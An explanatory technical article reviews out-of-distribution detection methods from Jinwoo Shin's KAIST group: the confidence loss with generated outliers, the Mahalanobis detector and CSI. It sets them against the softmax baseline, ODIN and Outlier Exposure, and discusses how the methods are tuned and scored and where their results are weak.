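# Out-of-distribution detection and confidence calibration in Jinwoo Shin's group at KAIST

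## The problem of unfamiliar inputs and the group that worked on it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution. A photograph of a house number is out-of-distribution for a network trained to sort pictures of animals. Jinwoo Shin's group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), partly with the University of Michigan and Google Brain, published three methods for detecting OOD inputs with image classifiers. The first (2017) trains the classifier to give low confidence to unfamiliar images. The second (2018) uses a distance measured inside an already trained network. The third, CSI (2020), learns from altered copies of the training images.

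Researchers studied this problem before it was called "out-of-distribution detection". *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces that phrase to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which also gave the field its standard tests. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) treats out-of-distribution detection, novelty detection and anomaly detection as the same task, and uses "novelty detection" in its title.

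### Why a classifier can be confident about noise

The last layer of an image classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class in the training data. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_N$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 100%, with no share for "none of the above". A digit classifier that receives a picture of a dog has to divide 100% among ten digits. The sensible output would be 10% each, but this seldom happens. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If nine logits are tied, the tenth class gets 50% when its logit leads by 2.2 and 91% when it leads by 4.5.

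*Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduces the problem with the example that networks that classify handwritten digits can be 91% confident about random noise. The figure comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel, who trained a small three-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then fed it images of pure Gaussian noise. The network's softmax confidence, meaning its highest class probability, averaged 91% on the noise, compared with 86% on real digits that it got wrong.

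### Thresholds, and how to score them

Detection is still possible when a classifier is confident on noise, because it is usually even more confident on real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which later papers call the baseline, uses this difference. It computes the softmax confidence $q(x)$ of an input $x$ and accepts the input as in-distribution if $q(x) \geq \delta$, where $\delta$ is a threshold. Otherwise, it classifies the input as OOD. The three KAIST methods keep this final step and differ in how they produce the score.

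A stricter threshold rejects more unfamiliar inputs but also more familiar ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of OOD inputs that it rejects. A common convention is to fix the TPR and report the TNR, so "TNR at 95% TPR" is the TNR when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar inputs. For example, with 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images, the threshold would let 950 of the familiar ones pass. If the detector rejects 325 of the unfamiliar ones, the TNR is 32.5%. Many papers instead report the false positive rate (FPR), the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, which would be 67.5%.

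The other common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The baseline's AUROC was 90% on the MNIST network with Gaussian noise, even though the network's confidence on the noise was 91%.

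But AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. The 32.5% in the example above is the baseline's measured result in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). In that test, the network was trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles), and the unfamiliar images were house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The baseline's AUROC was 89.9%, even though it let through about two thirds of the house numbers.

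Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are in use. Suppose 1 input in 100 is OOD and the detector has a TNR of 87% at 95% TPR. Out of 10,000 inputs, it rejects 87 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also 495 familiar ones, so about 85% of the inputs it rejects are familiar. Hendrycks and Gimpel were aware of this and also reported areas under precision-recall curves, which do depend on the mix of inputs.

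The baseline worked across images, text and speech, but it had a clear weakness. Its AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier given photographs of scenes, and 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on weblogs. The tagger's average confidence on the weblog words was 93%. Weblog prose is fairly close to newspaper prose, and inputs close to the training data were also hard for the next detector.

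### ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) proposed ODIN, the stronger of the two detectors that the KAIST group built on. ODIN changes the score in two ways without modifying the trained network.

The first change is temperature scaling: ODIN divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax.

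$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

Ordinary classification uses $T=1$, while ODIN's best results came with $T$ as high as 1,000. A high $T$ pushes all the probabilities towards an even split, so it isn't obvious why this helps. Suppose, with invented logits, that a picture of a dog produces 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes, and an unfamiliar picture produces 6 for one class and 2 for each of the other nine. At $T=1$ the dog picture gets a confidence of 73%, because "cat" takes nearly all of the rest, and the unfamiliar picture gets 86%, when it should score lower than the dog. At $T=1000$ the scores are 10.08% and 10.04%. The gap is tiny, but the dog picture now scores higher, so a threshold can separate the two correctly.

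Raising the temperature changes which logits matter. At $T=1$ the score depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the second-largest. At a high temperature it depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and all the others, which is 9 for the dog and 4 for the unfamiliar picture. Liang and colleagues derived this from a Taylor expansion, in which the score varies with $U_1 - U_2/2T$, where $U_1$ is the average gap and $U_2$ is the average squared gap. In their measurements, both tended to be larger for familiar images. A large $U_1$ helps by raising the score of these images, but a large $U_2$ lowers it, and a large $T$ shrinks the $U_2$ term. This also explains why raising $T$ beyond about 100 gained them little.

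The second change is a small alteration of the image itself. ODIN computes how the log of the top score would respond to a change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a tiny step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

The detector then scores $\tilde{x}$ instead of $x$. This change to the input is adapted from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a classifier get them wrong, but here it strengthens the classifier's existing answer. To a first approximation, the log score rises by $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this gradient tends to be larger for familiar images, so if a familiar and an unfamiliar image start with the same score, the familiar one's score usually rises more. If the step is too large, the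 approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

The table gives some of their results, converted to TNR at 95% TPR. TinyImageNet is a collection of photographs in 200 classes, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. DenseNet and Wide ResNet are network designs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Network | Baseline | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | DenseNet | 65.3% | 95.7% |
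| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | Wide ResNet (28 layers) | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | DenseNet | 32.2% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | DenseNet | 17.8% | 55.7% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | DenseNet | 15.9% | 18.9% |

The first row shows ODIN's main result, which is impressive. But the gain is much smaller for the same images on a different network, and ODIN hardly helps in the last row, where the unfamiliar images are classes held back from the same dataset. The first KAIST paper built on the dependence on the network. If a detector is only as good as the classifier it uses, one can try to train a better classifier.

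Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images set aside from each unfamiliar dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original method therefore ends up with a separate $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. In practice, nobody has samples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Liang and colleagues reported that it seemed not to matter which OOD images were used for tuning. The 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues instead tuned ODIN on adversarial examples, with no OOD images at all. Its TNR on the CIFAR-10 and house-number test fell from 86.6% to 40.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, it fell to 12.2%, below the baseline's 20.3%. This suggests that ODIN's best figures rely on having some real OOD images for tuning. It doesn't refute Liang and colleagues' claim, because Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method and adversarial examples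 may be a poor stand-in for house numbers.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

In most of machine learning a classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the images to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ test images into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

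$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

A bin that holds half the images, with 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, adds 2.5 percentage points to the expected calibration error (ECE). All the test images are in-distribution, so ECE does not measure calibration on unfamiliar ones.

The KAIST papers also use "calibration" to mean low confidence on OOD inputs. "Confidence-calibrated" has this meaning in the title of the 2017 paper, which leaves calibration in the usual sense to future work. The 2018 paper uses the term even more loosely, applying "calibration techniques" to any adjustment that helps its detection score separate in-distribution from OOD inputs. Tack and colleagues want confidence to be low both when the input is OOD and when the prediction is wrong.

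A classifier can have good calibration without good OOD detection, or the reverse. In one comparison in *CSI*, on photographs in 30 classes, switching from standard training to supervised contrastive learning (which pulls images of the same class together inside the network) cut the ECE from 5.08% to 3.12%. But the AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from a set of bird photographs dropped from 88.0% to 86.3%, and AUROC also dropped on four of the other seven OOD datasets. The results come from single training runs and the drops are small, so the safest reading is that better calibration on familiar data brought no general improvement in detecting unfamiliar data.

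Conversely, ODIN detects unfamiliar images well even though its scores are poorly calibrated, because detection only requires the scores to rank familiar images above unfamiliar ones. At $T=1000$, a ten-class network's scores are all close to 10%, while the DenseNet in the first row of the table classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Read as confidence, those scores would be about 85 percentage points too low, but ODIN still uses them to detect 95.7% of the unfamiliar images.

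### The people and the papers

Kimin Lee and Jinwoo Shin at KAIST wrote both of the earlier papers with Kibok Lee at the University of Michigan and Honglak Lee, who was at Michigan and Google Brain. The 2017 paper started as a workshop paper and appeared in full at the ICLR conference in 2018. The distance-based method followed at NeurIPS later that year. Jihoon Tack, Sangwoo Mo, Jongheon Jeong and Shin, all at KAIST, wrote *CSI*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2020.

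All three papers justify their work partly by briefly citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues on preventing accidents with machine-learning systems. Their examples of where errors could be dangerous are everyday ones, such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and an eye-scanning lock that someone fools.

The three papers are linked by Shin, the only author they share, and by citations. The 2018 paper compares its detector with the 2017 training method, and *CSI* cites both. The group's own list, ALINLAB's *Publications*, doesn't describe the papers as stages of a plan, and its entries from around 2018 also include work on crowdsourcing, power grids and approximate inference.

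Afterwards the group moved towards neighbouring problems, and ALINLAB lists a series of papers from 2020 to 2024 on certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a given size can change a classifier's answer. Jeong, from the *CSI* team, co-wrote most of them. Work on anomalies continued on a smaller scale. "CLIP Meets Diffusion", from 2025, combines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. But most of the 30 conference papers the group lists for 2025 are about generative models, language models or robotics.

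## Training a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images

The baseline and ODIN both start from an already trained classifier. In the 2017 paper, Lee and colleagues instead trained the classifier to give low confidence to unfamiliar images, then ran the same two detectors on it.

### The confidence loss

An ordinary classifier learns by minimising cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that it gives to the correct class. The confidence loss adds a second term, computed on a separate set of outliers:

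$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[-\log P_\theta(y|x)\right] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{P_{\mathrm{out}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{U}(y) \,\|\, P_\theta(y|x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution (equal probability for every class), and $\beta$ controls how much the new term counts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the classifier's prediction is from uniform.

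The outliers need no labels, because the second term only penalises the classifier for preferring some classes to others. With ten classes, a prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the other nine costs

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.91} + 9 \times 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.01} \approx 1.85 \text{ nats}$$

The KL penalty is measured in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. It is zero for a uniform prediction and 3.82 nats at 99% confidence, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. Swapping the two distributions in the KL term would cap the penalty at 2.30 nats, and a classifier that was almost certain about an outlier would get hardly any correction.

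The extra term could have made the classifier worse at its main job, but accuracy stayed about the same in the experiments.

### Outliers near the data

Nobody can collect examples of every kind of image that a classifier might be given. Lee and colleagues argued that outliers close to the training data are the most useful, and illustrated this with two classes of points clustered inside a square that runs from −50 to 50 in each direction. A small network trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square was still overconfident near the clusters. When they drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the clusters and unsure everywhere else in the large square, including areas that had no outliers in training.

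Part of the explanation is that the small box has 16% of the area of the large one, so the same 100 points are about six times as dense around the clusters. Lee and colleagues expected that adding enough points to the large box would have the same effect, but for images the number needed could be almost unlimited.

They also supposed, less convincingly, that low confidence at the edge of the data would spread to everything beyond it. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) tested the loss with outliers at the boundary and found that the classifier stayed confident far from the data. A plausible reason is that most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Far enough out along any straight line, the logits of such a network change at constant rates. Unless the highest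 rates are equal, the gap between the top logits keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100%.

### Generating the outliers

To get boundary outliers for images, Lee and colleagues adapted the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator $G$, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. The KAIST version adds one term to the usual loss:

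$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{U}(y) \,\|\, P_\theta(y|x)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\left[\log(1 - D(x))\right]$$

The last two terms are the ordinary GAN loss, which pulls the generated images towards the training data. The first term is the penalty from the confidence loss. Here the classifier is fixed, so the generator can only lower the penalty by producing images that leave the classifier unsure. A clear picture of a 7 does well on the GAN loss but has a high KL penalty. Noise may have a low penalty, but the discriminator easily classifies it as fake. Minimising the combined loss should therefore produce images at the edge of the training data.

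In a test with two clusters of points, the new GAN generated samples around the clusters' edges, while an ordinary GAN generated them inside the clusters. The result was less clear on handwritten digits, where some of the generated images still looked like digits. Vernekar and colleagues found that the generator missed part of the boundary.

The first term also relies on the questionable assumption that images that leave the classifier unsure are rare in the training data. Lee and colleagues use the KL penalty as a stand-in for how common an image is, but a sloppy digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 can be common and still leave the classifier unsure.

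The classifier and the GAN train together. Each round has three steps, using small random batches of images:

1. Adjust the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones better.
2. Adjust the generator so that its images look more real to the discriminator and have a lower KL penalty.
3. Adjust the classifier to lower its cross-entropy on real images and its KL penalty on generated ones.

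Lee and colleagues wrote that this procedure is guaranteed to converge because it steadily lowers the objective, but the first step raises the objective, so convergence doesn't follow. Procedures of this kind can cycle without converging. Suppose one player changes $x$ to lower the product $xy$ and another changes $y$ to raise it, taking turns with gradient steps of size 1. From $(x,y) = (1,0)$ they move to $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and after six rounds they are back at $(1,0)$ without ever reaching the solution at $(0,0)$. The KAIST training may still work well in practice, but experiments would have to show that.

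### The results and how far to trust them

The main experiments used a 13-layer VGGNet and the baseline detector. The table gives the true negative rate (TNR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR). LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Confidence loss, real outliers | Confidence loss, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
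| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9%* | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8%* | 25.4% |

The real outliers were CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN classifier and SVHN images for the CIFAR-10 classifier. An asterisk marks results on the dataset that supplied the training outliers.

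The house-number classifier, trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, learned to detect other photographs almost perfectly. But the CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with house numbers as outliers, learned to detect only house numbers and got slightly worse at detecting scenes. Lee and colleagues attribute this to house numbers not covering the other kinds of unfamiliar images.

They called it remarkable that the generator version, trained without any outlier dataset, outperformed the version trained on real outliers. The appendix supports this only for CIFAR-10. For SVHN, real outliers worked slightly better on both datasets the classifier had not seen. House numbers were a poor choice of real outliers for CIFAR-10, so beating them is weak evidence that generated outliers are better in general.

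The CIFAR-10 results also come from a weak classifier, which labeled only 80% of test images correctly, compared with about 95% for the DenseNet in the ODIN experiments. With ordinary training, its AUROC on LSUN was 40.7%, worse than chance. Training with the generator raised this to 75.1%, but the classifier still missed about 61% of the scenes at the usual threshold.

Tuning is a bigger problem because the generator version still needed real outliers for it, though not for training. For each unfamiliar dataset, Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 images to choose $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate, and they reported the best test result for each method. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) proposes tuning detectors on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, which are easier to obtain. The results also call for caution because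 later work found faults in resized test images and because, in the group's own 2018 paper, the Mahalanobis detector on an ordinary classifier usually beat ODIN on a classifier trained with the confidence loss.

Training with the generator also improved calibration in the usual sense. The 2017 paper's conclusion lists calibration as a future direction, but an appendix reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 18.45% to 14.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.30% to 5.13% on SVHN. Temperature scaling alone lowered the CIFAR-10 ECE much further, to 7.07%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 6.19%.

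### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the confidence loss and replaced the generator with a large collection of real images. Their penalty is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. This equals the KL penalty plus a constant (2.30 for ten classes), so it trains the classifier in the same way.

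For the CIFAR classifiers, the team took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing the CIFAR images. They then trained an already trained classifier for ten more passes through the data with the new term. They chose the term's weight using separate validation outliers, so they did not tune it on the test datasets.

Their false positive rate is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers, which reverses the definition given earlier. Averaged over the test datasets, Outlier Exposure cut this rate from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100.

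Hendrycks and colleagues also reran the KAIST code, using its default settings and a single network for all the test datasets. They then applied Outlier Exposure to the network trained with the generator.

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary training | With generator | Outlier Exposure added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Familiar images rejected | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
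| CIFAR-100 | Familiar images rejected | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

Without tuning on the test outliers, the generator barely helped, and on CIFAR-10 it caused more false alarms. Outlier Exposure did much better. The comparison somewhat favors it, since it had a huge supply of extra images and the generator may have needed different settings from the defaults, but anyone who can download such a collection has the same advantage. The generator was also harder to extend. Hendrycks and colleagues left larger images and text out of this comparison because the GAN could not produce them reliably.

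Their other experiments only partly support the advice to train on outliers near the data. For text, making the outliers more similar to the training data helped a lot, because otherwise the network could pick up on superficial differences. But giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest cases while making detection of noise slightly worse. More varied outliers also helped. When CIFAR-100 classes were used as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average area under the precision-recall curve rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30, and further classes added almost nothing. The poor results with house numbers in the KAIST experiments fit this pattern, since ten kinds of digit are neither close to animals and vehicles nor very varied.

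### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Methods that use better outliers still rely on the assumption that an unsure classifier is a sign of an unfamiliar image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this assumption is wrong in principle. Confidence depends on whether one of the known classes clearly fits best, which is a separate question from whether the image comes from a different source. A classifier can therefore be confident about an unfamiliar image or unsure about a familiar one.

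First, familiar images can be ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, show objects from several classes. Classifiers were much less certain about these, and the AUROC for separating them from images of new classes was only about 60%. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar overlap for classifiers trained on data with wrong labels, which give about the same scores to unfamiliar images as to familiar images they misclassify with low confidence.

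Classifiers can make confident predictions on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck. The problem persists in larger models. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three unfamiliar datasets, the baseline accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

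The same objection applies to detectors based on features, which are the numbers that a layer inside the network computes from an image. These detectors measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. But an odd picture of a familiar class can have distant features, and a picture of a new class can have features close to those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified these with 95% accuracy. But its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance between features, had an AUROC of 53.7%.

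They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to see how much of the error came from the features themselves. No detector using the same features could be expected to separate images that this "oracle" could not. Even with the largest model they tested, the oracle's error was over 5% on new classes similar to ImageNet's. Irrelevant features were a second source of error. Keeping only the most useful directions among the features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

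Outlier Exposure did better in their experiments. It improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. But it also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as blurred or noisy pictures. A classifier trained to be unsure about a wide range of images may also be unsure about some that it should handle.

An obvious fix is to add a class for "anything else", but studies disagree on how well this works. Vernekar and colleagues found that it did better than the confidence loss. It did worse in the 2017 KAIST paper, where a CIFAR-10 classifier with an extra class, trained with house numbers as outliers, detected none of the LSUN scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues also got weaker results with it. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why the choice of outliers matters. They trained a network on keyboards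 and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

The seriousness of this objection depends on how well we can expect a detector to do without knowing the outliers in advance. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the ideal score as the ratio $p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)$, which is how likely the input is among the outliers divided by how likely it is among familiar inputs, so the ideal score changes with the outliers. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 and gets an AUROC of 85.5%, while flagging high values gets 92.1%. If the unfamiliar values lie around −2 instead, flagging high values gets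 7.9%, but the model of familiar values still gets 85.5%.

So part of the gap between real detectors and the oracle comes from not knowing the outliers, and no method can remove that part. The example of the dogs and trucks is more serious. They look plainly different in the pictures, but the classifier lost that difference because its training did not require keeping it.

Responses so far have mostly built on the objection. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in 19 tests. Classifiers trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and detectors without such examples did worse. Balachandran also found that some failures come from faulty tests. In one document benchmark, the supposedly unfamiliar class was part of the training data. Removing it and retraining raised a detector's AUROC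 from 32.6% to 91.1%.

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) accepts the objection and rejects OOD detection as a test of its own uncertainty estimates. It prefers selective classification, which lets a model decline to answer when it is unsure and measures the accuracy of its remaining answers. By that standard, low confidence on an ambiguous familiar image is not a fault, because the classifier's answer may well be wrong. Confident mistakes about dogs are still a fault by either standard if the classifier could encounter dogs in use.

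## Measuring distance from the training data inside the network

The 2018 Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues scores an image by its features instead of its logits, and it works with any trained classifier without retraining.

### How the Mahalanobis detector works

The simplest version uses the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. This layer turns an image $x$ into a vector of features $f(x)$, with 512 numbers in the group's ResNet (a common network design). The detector first runs all $N$ training images through the network and computes the mean feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class $c$. It then computes a covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together:

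$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

There is only one such matrix, which all the classes share. The score of a new image is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of class $c$. The maximum selects the nearest class, so a familiar image should have a score close to zero and an unfamiliar one a very negative score. A threshold then separates the two, as in the baseline.

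The inverse covariance matrix makes Mahalanobis distance different from ordinary distance. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the class mean is $(0,0)$. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are both an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, and the second is four standard deviations away, which is very rare.

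Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One is a small change to the image, like ODIN's, except that it raises the distance-based score instead of the softmax score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x M(x)\right)$$

The other is to use several layers. The detector computes means, a covariance matrix and a score $M_\ell$ for each chosen layer $\ell$, and the final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. Lee and colleagues found the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by training a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input, on examples of familiar and unfamiliar images. Layers that don't help should get weights near zero. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, early layers often separated scenes and TinyImageNet photographs from familiar images better than the final features did.

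The same means and covariance can extend a classifier to new classes. The method computes the mean of each new class, updates the shared covariance, and assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the other half this way. On a measure that combines accuracy on old and new classes, the method scored 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for retraining only the softmax layer.

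### Does the theory justify the distance?

Lee and colleagues justified the score with a result from Gaussian discriminant analysis. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and that all classes have the same covariance $\Sigma$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class. The density of every class contains the factor $\exp(-\frac{1}{2} f(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x))$, which cancels, leaving

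$$P(y=c\,|\,x) = \frac{\exp\left(\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x) - \frac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \beta_c\right)}{\sum_{k} \exp\left(\mu_{k}^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x) - \frac{1}{2}\mu_{k}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_{k} + \log \beta_{k}\right)}$$

where $\beta_c$ is the share of images in class $c$. This has exactly the form of a softmax classifier's last layer. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian distributions.

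But the implication only goes one way. A softmax layer gives the probability of each class for given features, $P(c\,|\,f)$, and does not restrict how common those features are, $P(f)$, which is what a detector needs to estimate. For any distribution $P(f)$, Gaussian or not, defining the class distributions as $P(f\,|\,c) = P(c\,|\,f)\,P(f)/P(c)$ produces the same softmax probabilities.

As evidence for the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues showed that assigning images to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the nearest-mean method was 94.1% accurate and the softmax 93.6%. The nearest-mean method did a little worse in harder cases, such as a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet, where it was 73.5% accurate and the softmax 75.7%. These results show that the distances rank the classes well, but they are weak evidence that the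 distance to the nearest class measures unfamiliarity, because anything that adds the same amount to all the distances changes the nearest one without changing the ranking.

### The results, and their dependence on tuning

The evidence for the detector is therefore experimental. The table breaks down its performance for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

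| Detector | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, plain score | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| with the change to the image | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance beats the baseline but is far behind ODIN. Adding either refinement is enough to overtake ODIN, and using both adds a few more points. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the two refinements, which need tuning, unlike the plain distance.

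For the main results, Lee and colleagues tuned the size of the image change and the layer weights on samples from the same unfamiliar dataset they tested on. They also tried tuning on adversarial examples, and did the same for ODIN. The table shows how much the choice of tuning data affected TNR.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Network | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on adversarial examples | ODIN, tuned on OOD images |
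|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ResNet | 96.4% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ResNet | 91.9% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | ResNet | 90.9% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | DenseNet | 91.4% | 91.4% | 41.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 98.4% | 94.1% | 79.8% |

For CIFAR-100 against LSUN, the ResNet's result dropped from 90.9% to 56.6%, while the DenseNet's didn't change. Lee and colleagues wrote that their method, tuned without OOD images, beats even ODIN tuned with them, which is true in 15 of their 18 tests. The three exceptions all use house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The detector still did better than ODIN whenever both had the same kind of tuning data, so its advantage is real, but the headline figures come from tuning that requires knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like. Faults in the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images are another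 reason for caution.

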